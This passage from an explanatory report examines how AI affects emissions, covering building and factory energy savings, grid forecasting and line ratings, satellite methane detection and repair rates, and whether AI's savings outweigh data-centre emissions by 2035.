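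Recent results are similar. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues that reported savings of 14 to 21% from a learned controller in a working data centre. *Energy and AI* (2025), by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy, describes more cases. In Sweden, a municipal company replaced the conventional control systems in more than 600 schools with AI-based ones and cut the schools' electricity use by about 10%. In Singapore, new software for the existing controls at a company's regional headquarters identified savings of 23% in cooling energy. The IEA took such figures largely from companies that make or use these systems, and it does not explain how the companies accounted for changes in weather or occupancy.

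Researchers have published many more algorithms than field results. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, notes that developers of forecasting models rarely link better accuracy to actual energy savings.

Even a real trial can exaggerate the saving if it controls only part of a building. Suppose that in winter a controller lets one room cool by 1°C. The room then needs less heating for two reasons: it loses less heat to the outdoors, and it draws more heat from the warmer rooms around it. But the heaters in those other rooms must replace the heat they lose. If the room exchanges *h*<sub>out</sub> watts per degree with the outdoors and *h*<sub>in</sub> with the rest of the building, then

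apparent saving / real saving = (*h*<sub>out</sub> + *h*<sub>in</sub>) / *h*<sub>out</sub>.

This simple ratio assumes that heat costs the same throughout the building and that its price changes slowly. In *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) simulated a building with values of 45 and 90 watts per degree, so the apparent saving should be three times the real one. Over five cold days, the heating bill for the controlled quarter of the building fell by $1.83, but the bill for the rest rose by $1.21, so the whole building saved only $0.62. In a room with no outside walls, the entire apparent saving would be false.

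This problem affects much of the published evidence. Of 80 papers on field trials in commercial buildings, 46 describe trials that controlled only part of a building, and none of those 46 explicitly accounted for heat from neighbouring areas when reporting savings. Luo and colleagues largely avoided the problem because their controller ran the entire chiller plant.

### Factories

In a factory, a machine learning model can predict how temperatures, fuel mix and machine speeds affect energy use and product quality. Because energy is a large cost in heavy industry, engineers have already removed much of the waste, but the IEA estimates that AI can save another 2 to 6%. The steelmaker ArcelorMittal reports a 3% saving at a plant in Luxembourg and expects the project to pay for itself in less than two years. Heidelberg Materials and its partners report cutting energy use by 2.2% and fuel costs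 by 4.1% at a Czech cement plant.

Lighter industries have more energy waste left to remove. The IEA cites reductions of 25 to 42% in energy use per unit of output at factories associated with Siemens, Nvidia and Schneider Electric, but these factories combined AI with other changes such as robotics, so the figures do not show how much AI contributed.

AI can also reduce emissions by saving materials. Cement makers heat limestone to produce clinker, the main ingredient of cement, and the limestone releases carbon dioxide even if the heat comes from a clean source. They can replace some clinker with other materials, but these vary in quality, so cautious producers use more clinker than necessary. Better quality control lets them use less. More than a third of German cement plants use software from the company Alcemy, which reports that the share of clinker falls by about 3.5% on average. The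 IEA calculates that a plant making one million tonnes of cement a year would avoid about 40,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if it lowered this share by five percentage points.

### Wind and solar forecasts

A power grid must match supply to demand at every moment, but the output of wind and solar plants changes with the weather. A machine learning model can predict this output from weather forecasts and each site's past output. It can learn, for example, that a wind farm produces less in an east wind because some turbines block the wind from others. Operators use the predictions to decide hours ahead which other power stations should run.

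Britain's grid operator has used AI to improve its solar forecasts for up to eight hours ahead, according to the IEA. Google reported in 2019 that DeepMind's forecasts had raised the financial value of its wind power by about 20%, compared with selling the power without promising delivery at set times. This comparison does not show how much better the forecasts were than conventional ones, or whether they reduced emissions.

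Because forecasts can be wrong, operators keep a reserve of generation or storage that can supply extra power at short notice. Suppose that the forecast error has a standard deviation of 1 GW, and the operator holds three times that amount:

reserve = 3 × 1.0 GW = 3.0 GW.

A learned model with a 20% smaller error would reduce the reserve to 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 GW, assuming the worst errors shrink as much as the typical one. AI weather models do poorly on record-breaking extremes, which suggests that the worst errors may not shrink as much. Cutting the reserve would then make the grid less safe.

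The effect on emissions depends on what supplied the 0.6 GW that the operator no longer needs. It might have come from 1.2 GW of gas plants running at half power, and so also generating 0.6 GW. On a windy night, the operator could shut them down and replace their output with wind power that would otherwise go to waste. At roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, this would avoid 240 tonnes an hour. Without spare wind power, other gas plants would have to generate the 0.6 GW, and emissions would fall only slightly, because gas plants burn less fuel per megawatt-hour near full power.

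If batteries or hydroelectric dams had supplied the reserve, the better forecast would mostly lower costs. Emissions could even rise if the smaller reserve let the operator replace gas power with cheaper coal power.

### Faster power-flow calculations

Before changing which power stations run, an operator must check that no line will overload. Electricity divides among all the paths open to it, so the operator can't simply send it down an empty line. In a common simplified calculation, the flow between points *i* and *j* is

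*f*<sub>ij</sub> = (θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>j</sub>) / *x*<sub>ij</sub>.

Here θ describes the timing of the alternating voltage at each point, and *x* is the line's reactance, which measures how strongly it opposes alternating current. Suppose two lines run from a group of wind farms to a city, and line B has twice the reactance of line A. If the wind farms send 900 MW, A carries 600 MW and B carries 300 MW. But if B can safely carry only 250 MW, the two lines can deliver only 750 MW, even if A could carry more.

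A full calculation solves nonlinear equations for thousands of connections. Operators repeat it with each important line out of service, because the grid must keep working if one fails. They also try to find the cheapest generation plan that meets all these limits, a problem known as optimal power flow.

To speed this up, developers train emulators on cases that a conventional program has already solved. IBM Research has set up a working group called GridFM to develop such pre-trained models. For example, checking 1,000 possible failures under 100 weather forecasts requires 100,000 calculations, which would take almost 28 hours at one second each. An emulator that needs a thousandth of a second per calculation would finish in under two minutes, and the conventional program could then check the 500 most worrying cases in about eight minutes.

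Neural networks can predict power flows that are physically impossible, and the IEA lists this among the main technical obstacles to using AI on grids. The conventional check would expose such an error in the 500 selected cases, but it would miss a dangerous case that the network had wrongly ranked as safe. The network is most likely to make that mistake when the grid is in an unusual state, which is also when operators most need the calculation to be right.

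### The claim of 175 gigawatts

The IEA's full report, *Energy and AI*, estimates that dynamic line rating, which adjusts a line's limit to the weather, could unlock 115 to 175 GW of additional transmission capacity in existing lines. The report also notes that this technology "does not necessarily rely on AI". The IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* attributes the potential gain to AI and gives only the top of the range, as "up to" 175 GW. The agency's topic page, *Artificial intelligence*, omits "up to".

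Current heats a power line, and a hot line sags towards the ground. Operators traditionally set a fixed limit that assumes poor cooling, such as on a hot day with little wind. If *Q* is the heat that a metre of line can lose to its surroundings at its highest safe temperature, after subtracting the heat it absorbs from the sun, and *R* is its electrical resistance per metre, the largest safe current is

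*I*<sub>max</sub> = √(*Q*/*R*).

A wind that raises *Q* by 44% therefore allows 20% more current, since 1.2² = 1.44. According to the IEA, lines can typically carry 20 to 30% more than their fixed limit for about 90% of the year. Occasionally the weather is worse than the fixed limit assumes, so the true limit is lower, and direct measurement prevents an overload that the operator might miss.

Sensors and this heat calculation provide most of the gain, so crediting AI with the whole 175 GW is misleading. Machine learning can help by forecasting the wind along the line, so that operators can plan to use the extra capacity, and by comparing that option with others.

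Adding 175 GW of line capacity would also not necessarily deliver 175 GW more power. Raising line B's limit by 20% in the two-line example, from 250 to 300 MW, would increase the power reaching the city from 750 to 900 MW, while raising A's limit would add nothing. The French grid operator RTE estimates that equipping just 20 of its lines would maximise the benefits.

The savings can be very large on some lines. PPL Electric Utilities, an American company, saved $65 million in one year by relieving congestion on a single line, according to the IEA. Equipping a line typically costs a few hundred thousand dollars. Congestion is expensive because when a line is full, the operator must use more expensive power stations on the other side of it. Relieving it lowers emissions if the line then carries more wind or solar power, but not if it carries more coal power.

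### Why working tools go unused

Most grid operators still make little use of dynamic line rating, although several companies have shown that it works. AI faces similar resistance. In an IEA survey of grid operators from 13 countries, nearly 70% used AI to plan maintenance and the operation of equipment, and 54% used it to plan grid development. Only 23% used it in real-time operation, where the IEA expects the greatest benefit. In *AI and climate change*, the agency sees no momentum that would ensure wide adoption, so its projections of global savings are not forecasts. Extra consumption could also erode those savings.

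Many sites lack the necessary data. A controller needs records of how the equipment behaved under different settings, but some buildings have no connected sensors, and others store their data in formats that outside software cannot read. Companies may also refuse to share data for commercial reasons. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in April 2026, reports that open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption.

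In the IEA's survey of energy companies, a lack of digital skills was the largest barrier to using AI. According to a World Economic Forum article, the companies lack these skills partly because technology firms offer data scientists far more pay than utilities do. A grid operator also needs people who understand power systems well enough to notice when a model's recommendation is wrong.

Fear of blame also discourages operators from using AI. An engineer who wastes some fuel by following the usual procedure will probably never have to explain it, but one who trusts new software before a blackout will. Regulations can require operators to explain their decisions in writing, and the IEA finds that current AI systems cannot provide a clear enough rationale. Some operators therefore use AI only to advise staff, which keeps a person responsible, though it is slower. The cooling controller's fixed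 list of settings and its fallback to the old rules also limit the harm it can do. A general-purpose AI agent with wider access would bring further risks.

The way utilities earn money can be an even stronger obstacle. In many places, a regulator lets a utility recover the cost of what it builds from customers and earn a return on the investment, so the utility can profit more from a more expensive solution. At an illustrative return of 8%, a new $100 million line would earn the utility $8 million in its first year. Sensors costing $500,000 would earn it $40,000, even if they saved customers $20 million and made the new line unnecessary.

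Regulators can change this by letting utilities keep part of what they save. With a 10% share of the $20 million, the utility would receive $2 million. That is still less than the new line would earn, but the utility would not have to raise $100 million first. Regulators can also require better line ratings. In 2021 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered transmission companies to adjust their line limits for air temperature, though it did not require them to account for wind.

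## Does finding methane leaks from space get them repaired?

Methane is the main component of natural gas and causes about a third of today's warming, according to UNEP (2026). It leaves the atmosphere much faster than carbon dioxide, so cutting it slows warming within years. Oil and gas companies can often stop a very large leak cheaply by replacing a valve or relighting a flare. Satellites and machine learning now find thousands of plumes a year, but few alerts lead to a confirmed repair. By November 2026, UNEP had confirmed emissions cuts at 46 of the more than 1,500 sources it had reported to governments and companies.

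### How a satellite sees methane

Sunlight passes down through the air, reflects off the ground and passes up through the air again to the satellite. Methane absorbs infrared light near 1.65 and 2.3 micrometres (*Daily detection and quantification of methane leaks using Sentinel-3*, 2022). At each wavelength, the light that reaches the satellite is

*L* = *L*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*kX*</sup>.

Here *L*<sub>0</sub> is the light that would arrive without the leak, *X* is the extra methane along the light's path, and *k* is how strongly methane absorbs that wavelength. If *kX* is 0.02, the plume dims the light by 2%.

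Dark rock can also dim the light by 2%, so one wavelength is not enough. EMIT, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station, records hundreds of narrow wavelength bands for each 60-metre square of ground. Rock tends to dim many neighbouring bands together, whereas methane dims them in a distinctive pattern. A calculation called a matched filter measures how much of this pattern each square contains:

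α = (*x* − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹*t* / (*t*ᵀΣ⁻¹*t*).

In this formula, *x* is the light recorded from the square in each band, μ is the average for the surrounding ground, and *t* is the change that one unit of methane would cause. Σ describes how the ground varies, and dividing by it gives less weight to bands where that variation is large. The result, α, estimates the extra methane above the square.

The resulting map still contains many false signals, because surfaces such as roads, solar panels, mountain ridges and desert dunes can absorb light much as methane does.

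### How a network and an analyst find the plume

UNEP runs the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which tells governments and companies about large leaks. In *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources*, Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues (2025) describe the neural network that MARS uses to search its most detailed images. The network receives a methane map and an ordinary colour picture of the same place, and estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a plume. The picture helps it learn, for example, that a bright line on the methane map that follows a road is probably the road and not methane. The team built the network using 3,806 plumes that analysts had outlined by hand and 5,965 places where they had found none.

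Most of the training images showed places with oil and gas equipment, so the network produced many false alarms over cities, rivers and mountains, which were unlike the images it was trained on. The team therefore trained five copies of the network from different random starting weights and averaged their outputs. The outputs tend to differ over unfamiliar ground, which lowers the average and prevents some false alarms.

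Růžička and colleagues tested the methods on 200 full EMIT images, each covering about 77 by 75 kilometres. The images contained 311 known plumes.

| Method | Plumes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold on the methane map | 225 | 79,273 |
| One network (average of five) | 213 | 3,565 |
| Five networks combined | 207 | 1,501 |

The combined networks detected 67% of the plumes, slightly fewer than the simple threshold did, but raised 98% fewer false alarms. About one in eight of their alarms was a real plume. That share is probably much lower in routine use, because the test images contained an average of 1.6 plumes each, while analysts confirmed only about one plume for every nine images in the first eleven months of operation.

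Analysts can tolerate this many false alarms because they reject them quickly. They compare each candidate with the wind direction, maps of pipelines and wells, and earlier images of the site. A patch that keeps the same shape on every pass is probably part of the ground. At least two analysts must confirm a plume, and a third checks it before UNEP sends an alert. According to *AI helping UN detect methane emissions*, published by the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), AI lets the analysts process 12 to 15 times more data.

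To estimate the leak rate *Q*, they add up the extra methane in the plume, *M*, and divide it by the time the wind needs to carry gas across the plume:

*Q* = *UM*/*L*,

where *U* is the wind speed and *L* is the plume's length, which they calculate from its area. Suppose that a plume 600 metres long contains 83 kilograms of extra methane and the wind blows at 2 metres per second. The gas crosses the plume in five minutes, so the leak must supply 83 kilograms every five minutes, or about one tonne an hour. If the wind actually blew at 3 metres per second, the true rate would be 1.5 tonnes an hour.

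Satellites can detect only leaks of more than about 100 kilograms an hour, according to UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025). Most of the leaks they find are far larger, and three-quarters of the events MARS observed exceeded 1.5 tonnes an hour. Sea, snow, cloud and mountains make detection harder. Most of the satellites pass overhead around noon, so they can miss a valve that opens only at night.

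### From an image to a repair in Libya

In 2025 the wind blew out a flare at Zaggut Station, in Libya's Waha oil field. A flare burns unwanted gas, and an unlit one releases it as methane. Růžička and colleagues report that their network detected the plume. An alert then goes through the following steps, which the IEA's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* sets out:

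1. Analysts confirm the plume and use maps and ownership records to identify the site and its probable operator.
2. UNEP emails the government, usually one to seven days after the satellite's pass. The alert gives the location, the time, the estimated leak rate and pictures of the plume.
3. An official checks who runs the site and passes on the alert. If the operator belongs to UNEP's Oil and Gas Methane Partnership, a voluntary reporting scheme, UNEP also writes to it directly.
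4. The operator looks for the source, repairs it if possible, and reports the cause. At Zaggut, the operator relit the flare on 6 June 2025, which ended the release.
5. UNEP checks later images of the site. Thirty days after the alert, it publishes the emissions data and whether anyone has replied.

Růžička and colleagues count Zaggut as the only repair their network clearly made possible. They also describe repairs in Argentina, Oman and Azerbaijan, but in those cases they ran the network on archived images to check that the leaks had stopped.

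A moderate leak of one tonne an hour releases 720 tonnes of methane in 30 days. Over 20 years, a tonne of methane warms the climate about 82.5 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide, so the leak would cause as much warming as about 59,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Repairing it on day 10 would prevent two-thirds of the emissions. The IEA recommends completing the whole response within 90 days for a leak of this size at a site with no earlier plumes, and within 30 days for the most urgent cases, so a month-long leak could end by itself before an official missed any deadline.

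### How many alerts lead to repairs

UNEP counts an alert as answered when someone investigates it and sends back information, even if nobody has repaired anything. The share of answered alerts rose sharply in 2025 and then almost stopped rising.

| Date | Alerts answered | Sources with confirmed cuts |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 1% | 6 |
| October 2025 | 12% | 25 |
| June 2026 | 13% | more than 40 |
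| November 2026 | no worldwide figure | 46 |

Energy Connects' *Polluters Are Starting to Heed to UN Methane Warnings* reports that UNEP had confirmed 25 repairs by October 2025, 19 of them since the previous November. The latest count comes from a UNEP statement of 12 November 2026, printed in Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026). By then, 13 countries were answering at least 80% of their alerts, and nine of them answered all. UNEP wants to help countries answer 80% of their alerts by 2030, but a country could meet that target without repairing any leaks.

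One leaking well can trigger many alerts, but counting sources instead of alerts gives similar results. *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System* (Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system had sent alerts about more than 5,600 plumes from over 1,500 sources. Governments and companies had explained the cause and current state of about 170 of these sources, or 11%. The 46 sources with confirmed emission cuts are about 3% of the total.

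The other 97% are not necessarily still leaking. Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues, who run the system, say that most of the plumes that governments and companies explained to them came from short releases the operator was permitted to make, such as during maintenance or an emergency. Those governments and companies have an obvious interest in calling a release permitted. Some operators may also have repaired leaks without telling UNEP. Other sources need expensive work that takes months or years.

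UNEP's estimate of the benefit also needs care, because it seems to measure what the sources emitted before they stopped. Its November statement says countries and operators made total cuts equal to taking 26 million cars off the road for a year, which works out at about 1.3 million tonnes of methane. According to Baker's *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023*, the first 41 sources had released 1.2 million tonnes since early 2023. Adding the 125,000 tonnes that UNEP gives for the five newest cases produces almost exactly the same total. The amount prevented depends on how long the sources would have continued emitting.

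A leak in Algeria would probably have continued for years if UNEP had not contacted the government and the company. UNEP's *Satellite data to methane action* shows plumes at the Hassi Messaoud oil field in images from 1999 to 2024, and estimates the leak at 27,500 tonnes a year. After UNEP contacted them, an image from October 2024 showed no plume for the first time. The relit flare in Libya is weaker evidence that satellite detection leads to repairs, since staff at the station might have noticed anyway that the flare was out.

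### What makes governments and companies respond

Countries that name an official to receive the alerts reply far more often. According to the IEA, countries with such a contact respond to alerts about nearly a third of sources, compared with 2% across the 14 countries without one. Nine of those 14 have never replied. When a country has no named contact, UNEP sends the alert to that country's representative to UNEP and hopes it reaches someone who can call the operator.

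Part of this difference may exist because governments that already want to cut methane are more likely to name a contact. Comparing each country's replies before and after it named one would be a better test. Still, if every country replied as often as those with a contact, the worldwide response rate would more than double. By comparison, a perfect detector would have found only 50% more plumes in the test by Růžička and colleagues.

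There is weaker evidence that a legal duty to act gets leaks repaired. Recipients have no duty to act on an alert alone, and UNEP lets them decide how to respond. The IEA recommends that governments give officials the power to demand an answer and a repair, which is sensible, since companies can otherwise ignore an alert without penalty. But the IEA has not measured whether countries with such powers get more leaks repaired.

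The EU methane regulation puts pressure on foreign producers through their customers. *A protocol for independent verification of methane emissions* explains that importers must disclose methane data and show that the producers' monitoring is equivalent to what the EU requires. These rules mainly concern measurement and reporting, so a producer could comply and still be slow to repair a leak. UNEP describes its Oil and Gas Methane Partnership as a foundation of the regulation, and the partnership grew from 153 companies in 2025 to 164 in November 2026. The import rules may have encouraged companies to join, but Asian gas buyers also use the partnership's data, and nobody has shown that the regulation raised the response rate.

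Publicity seems to have helped in Turkmenistan. According to the Irish Examiner's *‘Breakthrough’ as Turkmenistan starts fixing ‘mindboggling’ methane mega-leaks*, sources in the capital say that the furore over reports of enormous leaks prompted the government to work with the UN and the EU. In December 2023 the country joined the Global Methane Pledge, an international promise to cut emissions by 30% by 2030. Workers repaired the first leak, at a faulty well, in November 2024. Three of the six large sources that stopped in early 2026 were also in Turkmenistan. Diplomats were pressing the government at the same time, so this progress can't be attributed to publicity alone.

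Cheap repairs happen quickly once someone looks for the leak. In Oman, an operator fixed a faulty valve and a leaking pipe within 48 hours of the alert. According to UNEP, a company in Nigeria ended a six-month leak in under two weeks by replacing faulty equipment. Workers in Kazakhstan found a leaking valve by listening, looking, smelling and applying soap foam. Other repairs often take one to eight months and sometimes more than a year, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Canada plugs ‘major source’ of methane emissions*. But low cost isn't enough to get leaks repaired. UNEP says that many large leaks need only simple repairs, yet most of its alerts still go unanswered.

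### The loss of MethaneSAT

The Environmental Defense Fund, an American charity, launched the satellite MethaneSAT in March 2024 to map methane across whole oil and gas regions, including many small leaks that together may emit more than a few large ones. Controllers lost contact with it in mid-2025, and the charity had no replacement, so the measurements ended after little more than a year.

UNEP's alerts continued without interruption because MARS draws on 17 satellites and had used MethaneSAT only as an archive. Most of the images its AI models search come from public missions, such as the European Sentinel-2 and the American Landsat series, whose operators plan successors long before a satellite fails. Governments built many of these satellites for other purposes and would probably keep flying them even if donors lost interest in methane.

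Losing EMIT would be a harder test, because it supplied 77% of the alerts in the first eleven months of Růžička and colleagues' network. They describe EMIT's mission as extended "at least until 2026". The network also uses images from two European satellites, EnMAP and PRISMA, but these photograph only the places someone has requested, so they are less likely to discover a leak nobody suspected.

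Governments and charities fund the alert system. UNEP's donors include the European Commission, Germany, Australia, Japan, Canada, the Bezos Earth Fund and Google's charitable arm, and Bloomberg Philanthropies is paying for part of the system's expansion. Money for the repairs and equipment that cut methane is harder to find. UA.News' *France proposes 2030 methane target for oil and gas sector* cites an estimate that tracked funding for these measures fell from $7.7 billion in 2021 to $5.2 billion in 2023, about 4% of what countries would need to spend each year to meet the Global Methane Pledge.

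## Do the emissions saved by AI exceed those it causes?

AI runs in data centres, buildings full of computers that also handle e-mail, video and most other online services. Their electricity use caused about 180 million tonnes (Mt) of carbon dioxide emissions in 2024, according to the IEA. In April 2025 the agency estimated that existing AI tools could avoid 1,400 Mt in 2035 if factories, vehicles and buildings adopted them widely. It expected data centres to emit roughly 300 Mt in 2035, though IEA analysts writing in RiEnergia, an Italian energy magazine, put the figure at up to 500 Mt if AI spreads rapidly. On these figures AI could save far more than it emits, but most of the savings depend on decisions that nobody has yet made, while the data centres are already being built.

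### The electricity that data centres use

The IEA estimates data-centre electricity from the number of servers that manufacturers ship. A server draws power even when it has nothing to do, so its average power is

*P* = *P*<sub>idle</sub> + *u*(*P*<sub>max</sub> − *P*<sub>idle</sub>),

where *u* is the share of its capacity in use. A server that draws 200 watts when idle and 1,000 watts at most will average 600 watts at half capacity. The building also needs power for cooling and other equipment. In 2025 that added 38% on average, which brings the total for this server to about 830 watts.

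The world's data centres used an estimated 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), the IEA's update of its 2025 report. The update projects about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of global electricity demand. For 2035, its central projection is 1,193 TWh, and its other cases range from 942 to 1,637 TWh. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres' consumption grew by 17% that year, while total electricity demand grew by 3%. Consumption in data centres built mainly for AI grew by 50%.

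The IEA finds that the energy AI needs for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But generating a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than answering a simple text question. If every task needs a tenth of the electricity it did last year, but a company replaces each simple question with an agent task that uses 500 times as much electricity as the question, the company's AI electricity use rises fiftyfold.

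The 2026 update projects that data centres will emit about 350 Mt in 2035, twice the 2024 figure. Their electricity use nearly triples over the same period, but emissions grow more slowly because the IEA expects power to become cleaner. Its figures work out to 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour in 2024 and 0.29 tonnes in 2035. If the power supply got no cleaner, the same data centres would emit about 520 Mt in 2035.

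These totals cover every use of data centres, and the IEA says AI's share is unknown. They exclude emissions from backup generators, making chips and constructing buildings.

### How the IEA arrives at 1,400 million tonnes

The IEA took AI tools that companies already use, estimated how much each saves, and asked what would happen if whole sectors adopted them. In simplified form,

saving = sector's emissions × share that adopts the tool × saving where adopted.

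If a sector emits 1,000 Mt and 60% of it adopts a tool that cuts emissions by 5%, the sector avoids 30 Mt. The IEA calls the sum of such savings its Widespread Adoption Case. The case assumes that many of today's barriers disappear but some remain, such as poor digital infrastructure in some regions.

Industry and transport account for most of the 1,400 Mt. About two-thirds of the industrial saving comes from using less electricity, mainly in light industry, where some factories could save more than 10%. In transport, trucks, cars and buses provide about two-thirds of the saving. Roughly half of that comes from better management of freight fleets, which the IEA assumes 50 to 70% of the sector will adopt, depending on the country. Aircraft, ships and trains save fuel through better routes. Buildings contribute less because few homes have the sensors and controls the software needs.

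The estimate counts only the sectors that consume energy, so it excludes savings at power stations and from methane repairs. It also excludes future breakthroughs.

The weakest step is extrapolating from individual sites to whole sectors, which Spencer and Singh acknowledge is uncertain. Companies are more likely to publicise a trial that worked than one that failed, and a trial in one part of a building can greatly overstate the saving. An ordinary factory that adopts the tool in 2033 may also have worse data and fewer engineers than the one in the case study.

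The IEA also gives two different percentages for the same saving. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the agency's figure of "around 5%" of energy-related emissions in 2035, but the detailed chapter of the IEA's report gives around 4%. The saving of 1,400 Mt is 4% of the 35,000 Mt that fuel combustion emitted in 2024. UNEP's most favourable path requires the world to cut emissions by about 26,000 Mt between 2025 and 2035, and the full saving would supply about a twentieth of that cut.

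Nothing yet ensures such adoption, so the IEA warns that the total effect of these tools could still be marginal in 2035. The savings would match the data centre emissions in its 2025 central projection only if companies installed the tools in about a third of energy-intensive industry, a quarter of high-tech industry and 15% of other light industry.

The 2026 update expresses the potential as energy, at 13 to 14 exajoules (EJ) a year by 2035 (one EJ is about 278 TWh), or about 3% of the energy that reaches final users. This is not much higher than the earlier estimate, and the update does not find that adoption has caught up. Policies to promote AI in the energy sector cover less than half of the world's energy demand.

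### Why another study finds up to 5,400 million tonnes

*Green and intelligent*, by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues (2025), gives a much larger figure. It estimates that AI could cut emissions by 3,200 to 5,400 Mt of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2035 in three sectors alone.

| Sector | Saving in 2035 (Mt) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1,800 | Solar and wind plants deliver up to 20% more power |
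| Meat and dairy | 900–3,000 | Substitutes take 18–50% of the market, instead of 8–14% |
| Cars | 500–600 | People share more trips and buy more electric cars |

Only cars appear in both this estimate and the IEA's. Stern and colleagues also counted food and power generation, while the IEA also counted factories, buildings and freight. The larger number therefore does not come from greater optimism about the same tools.

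To predict how fast a product spreads, Stern and colleagues rated its affordability, attractiveness and accessibility on a five-step scale. They then judged how AI would improve these ratings by 2035 and converted the new ratings into a market share, using curves fitted to the spread of earlier technologies. Although the curves have some basis in history, the 2035 ratings are judgements, and a small change in them can add hundreds of millions of tonnes to the result.

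More than half of the 5,400 Mt depends on people giving up meat and dairy. In the most ambitious scenario, AI helps companies design proteins that taste better and cost no more than the animal product in every category. Food companies would then have to build the factories, and consumers would have to change what they eat within nine years. Even then, crediting AI with the whole saving would be generous.

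The assumption about electricity is also doubtful. Better forecasts help operators use solar power they would otherwise waste, but they do not increase the amount the panels can generate. If a solar farm wastes 5% of its possible output, perfect forecasting would raise its deliveries by about 5%, not 20%. Stern and colleagues take the 20% from a paper on wind power and apply it to solar power too. *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*, a summary of the IEA's 2025 report, gives a saving of 120 Mt for a 1% increase in the use of renewables. At that rate, saving 1,800 Mt would take an increase of about 15%.

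Stern and colleagues compare their estimated savings with data-centre emissions of 400 to 1,600 Mt, a range that also counts all uses. The upper figure far exceeds the IEA's, partly because they assume that electricity use keeps growing after 2030 at the same annual rate as before. They left out the rebound effect and any use of AI in polluting industries. They rightly criticise earlier estimates from Microsoft with PwC and from Google with BCG, since companies that sell AI produced them without peer review or full disclosure of their methods. Their own study passed peer review, but its data are not public either. The consultancy Systemiq, which employs several of the authors, holds the data.

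### When savings lead to more consumption

The rebound effect is the extra consumption that follows an efficiency gain and cancels part of the saving. Suppose that software cuts the fuel a car needs per kilometre by 20%. Driving becomes cheaper, so people drive more. The IEA cites studies in which a 10% fall in fuel prices raises fuel use by 1 to 3%. If drivers respond to cheaper kilometres in the same way, at the upper end they will drive about 6% further. Fuel use then falls to

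0.80 × 1.06 = 0.848

of its old level. The saving is 15.2% instead of 20%, so the rebound is 24%.

Self-driving cars could cause a much larger rebound. The IEA reports that efficient driving and routing could cut their fuel use by more than 20%. But people could travel more by car if they can work or sleep on the way, and some would otherwise have taken a train. With a 20% cut in fuel per kilometre, 25% more driving would cancel the saving, since 0.80 × 1.25 = 1. If driving rose further, the more efficient cars would increase total fuel use, which is known as the Jevons paradox.

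AI could also raise energy use by making people richer. Spencer and Singh use projections from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development to estimate that AI could make the world economy 1.3 to 3.8% larger in 2035 than it would be without AI. This growth would raise energy demand by 6 to 19 exajoules (EJ), while wide use of AI to save energy would lower it by about 14 EJ. Data centres would use a further 4.3 EJ in the central projection.

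Spencer and Singh warn against adding these figures together. They have far better evidence for data-centre demand, which they can check against construction, than for AI's effect on growth. Their percentages also suggest that the 19 EJ includes energy lost in power stations and the 14 EJ does not. Still, the comparison shows that faster growth could outweigh all the energy that the efficiency tools save. How much that would warm the climate depends on whether the extra energy comes from coal or solar panels. The IEA expects energy policy and technology to affect demand much more than AI-driven growth does.

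### The balance in 2035

A simple formula combines these effects, apart from economic growth:

net saving = potential × share adopted × (1 − rebound) − AI's emissions.

The IEA's 1,400 Mt can serve as the potential. It already assumes incomplete adoption, so a share of 0.5 means half of what the IEA assumed, not half of all factories and vehicles. With a rebound of 30%, the saving is

1,400 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 490 Mt.

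That roughly cancels the 500 Mt that data centres would emit in the rapid-growth case. Both the 0.5 and the 30% are illustrative, because nobody has measured either for AI across the world economy.

Attributing all 500 Mt to AI overstates its emissions, since people would still stream films and store photographs without it. Counting only the increase since the IEA published its estimate in 2025 gives 500 − 180 = 320 Mt, and a net saving of 170 Mt. This correction is rough, because AI already caused some of the earlier 180 Mt and other services will cause some of the growth. The table repeats the calculation for the 350 Mt in the IEA's 2026 update. Its last column shows how much of the assumed adoption would be enough for the savings to equal the emissions.

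| Emissions charged to AI | Amount (Mt) | Net saving (Mt) | Adoption needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres, rapid growth | 500 | −10 | 51% |
| Increase since 2025, rapid growth | 320 | 170 | 33% |
| All data centres, 2026 projection | 350 | 140 | 36% |
| Increase since 2025, 2026 projection | 170 | 320 | 17% |

AI could therefore offset its own emissions with much less adoption than the IEA assumed, if the rebound stays moderate. With a rebound of 70%, the saving before subtracting AI's emissions would be 210 Mt, and only the last row would still show a net saving. But the largest net saving in the table is only about 0.5% of the world's current greenhouse gas emissions.

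The overall balance is also a poor guide to whether a particular tool is worth using. A program that controls a cooling plant needs very little computing, and most of the new data centres would exist without it. An engineer should compare the electricity the controller uses with the electricity it saves, and nearly any working controller will save more than it uses. Those savings do not offset the emissions of an unrelated chatbot, though companies that sell both have an interest in presenting them together.

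### More oil and new gas plants

The IEA's figure of 1,400 Mt does not subtract emissions from the oil and gas that AI helps companies extract. These companies use machine learning to interpret underground surveys, simulate reservoirs and predict equipment failures. They owned 24 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in 2024, up from 11 in 2000.

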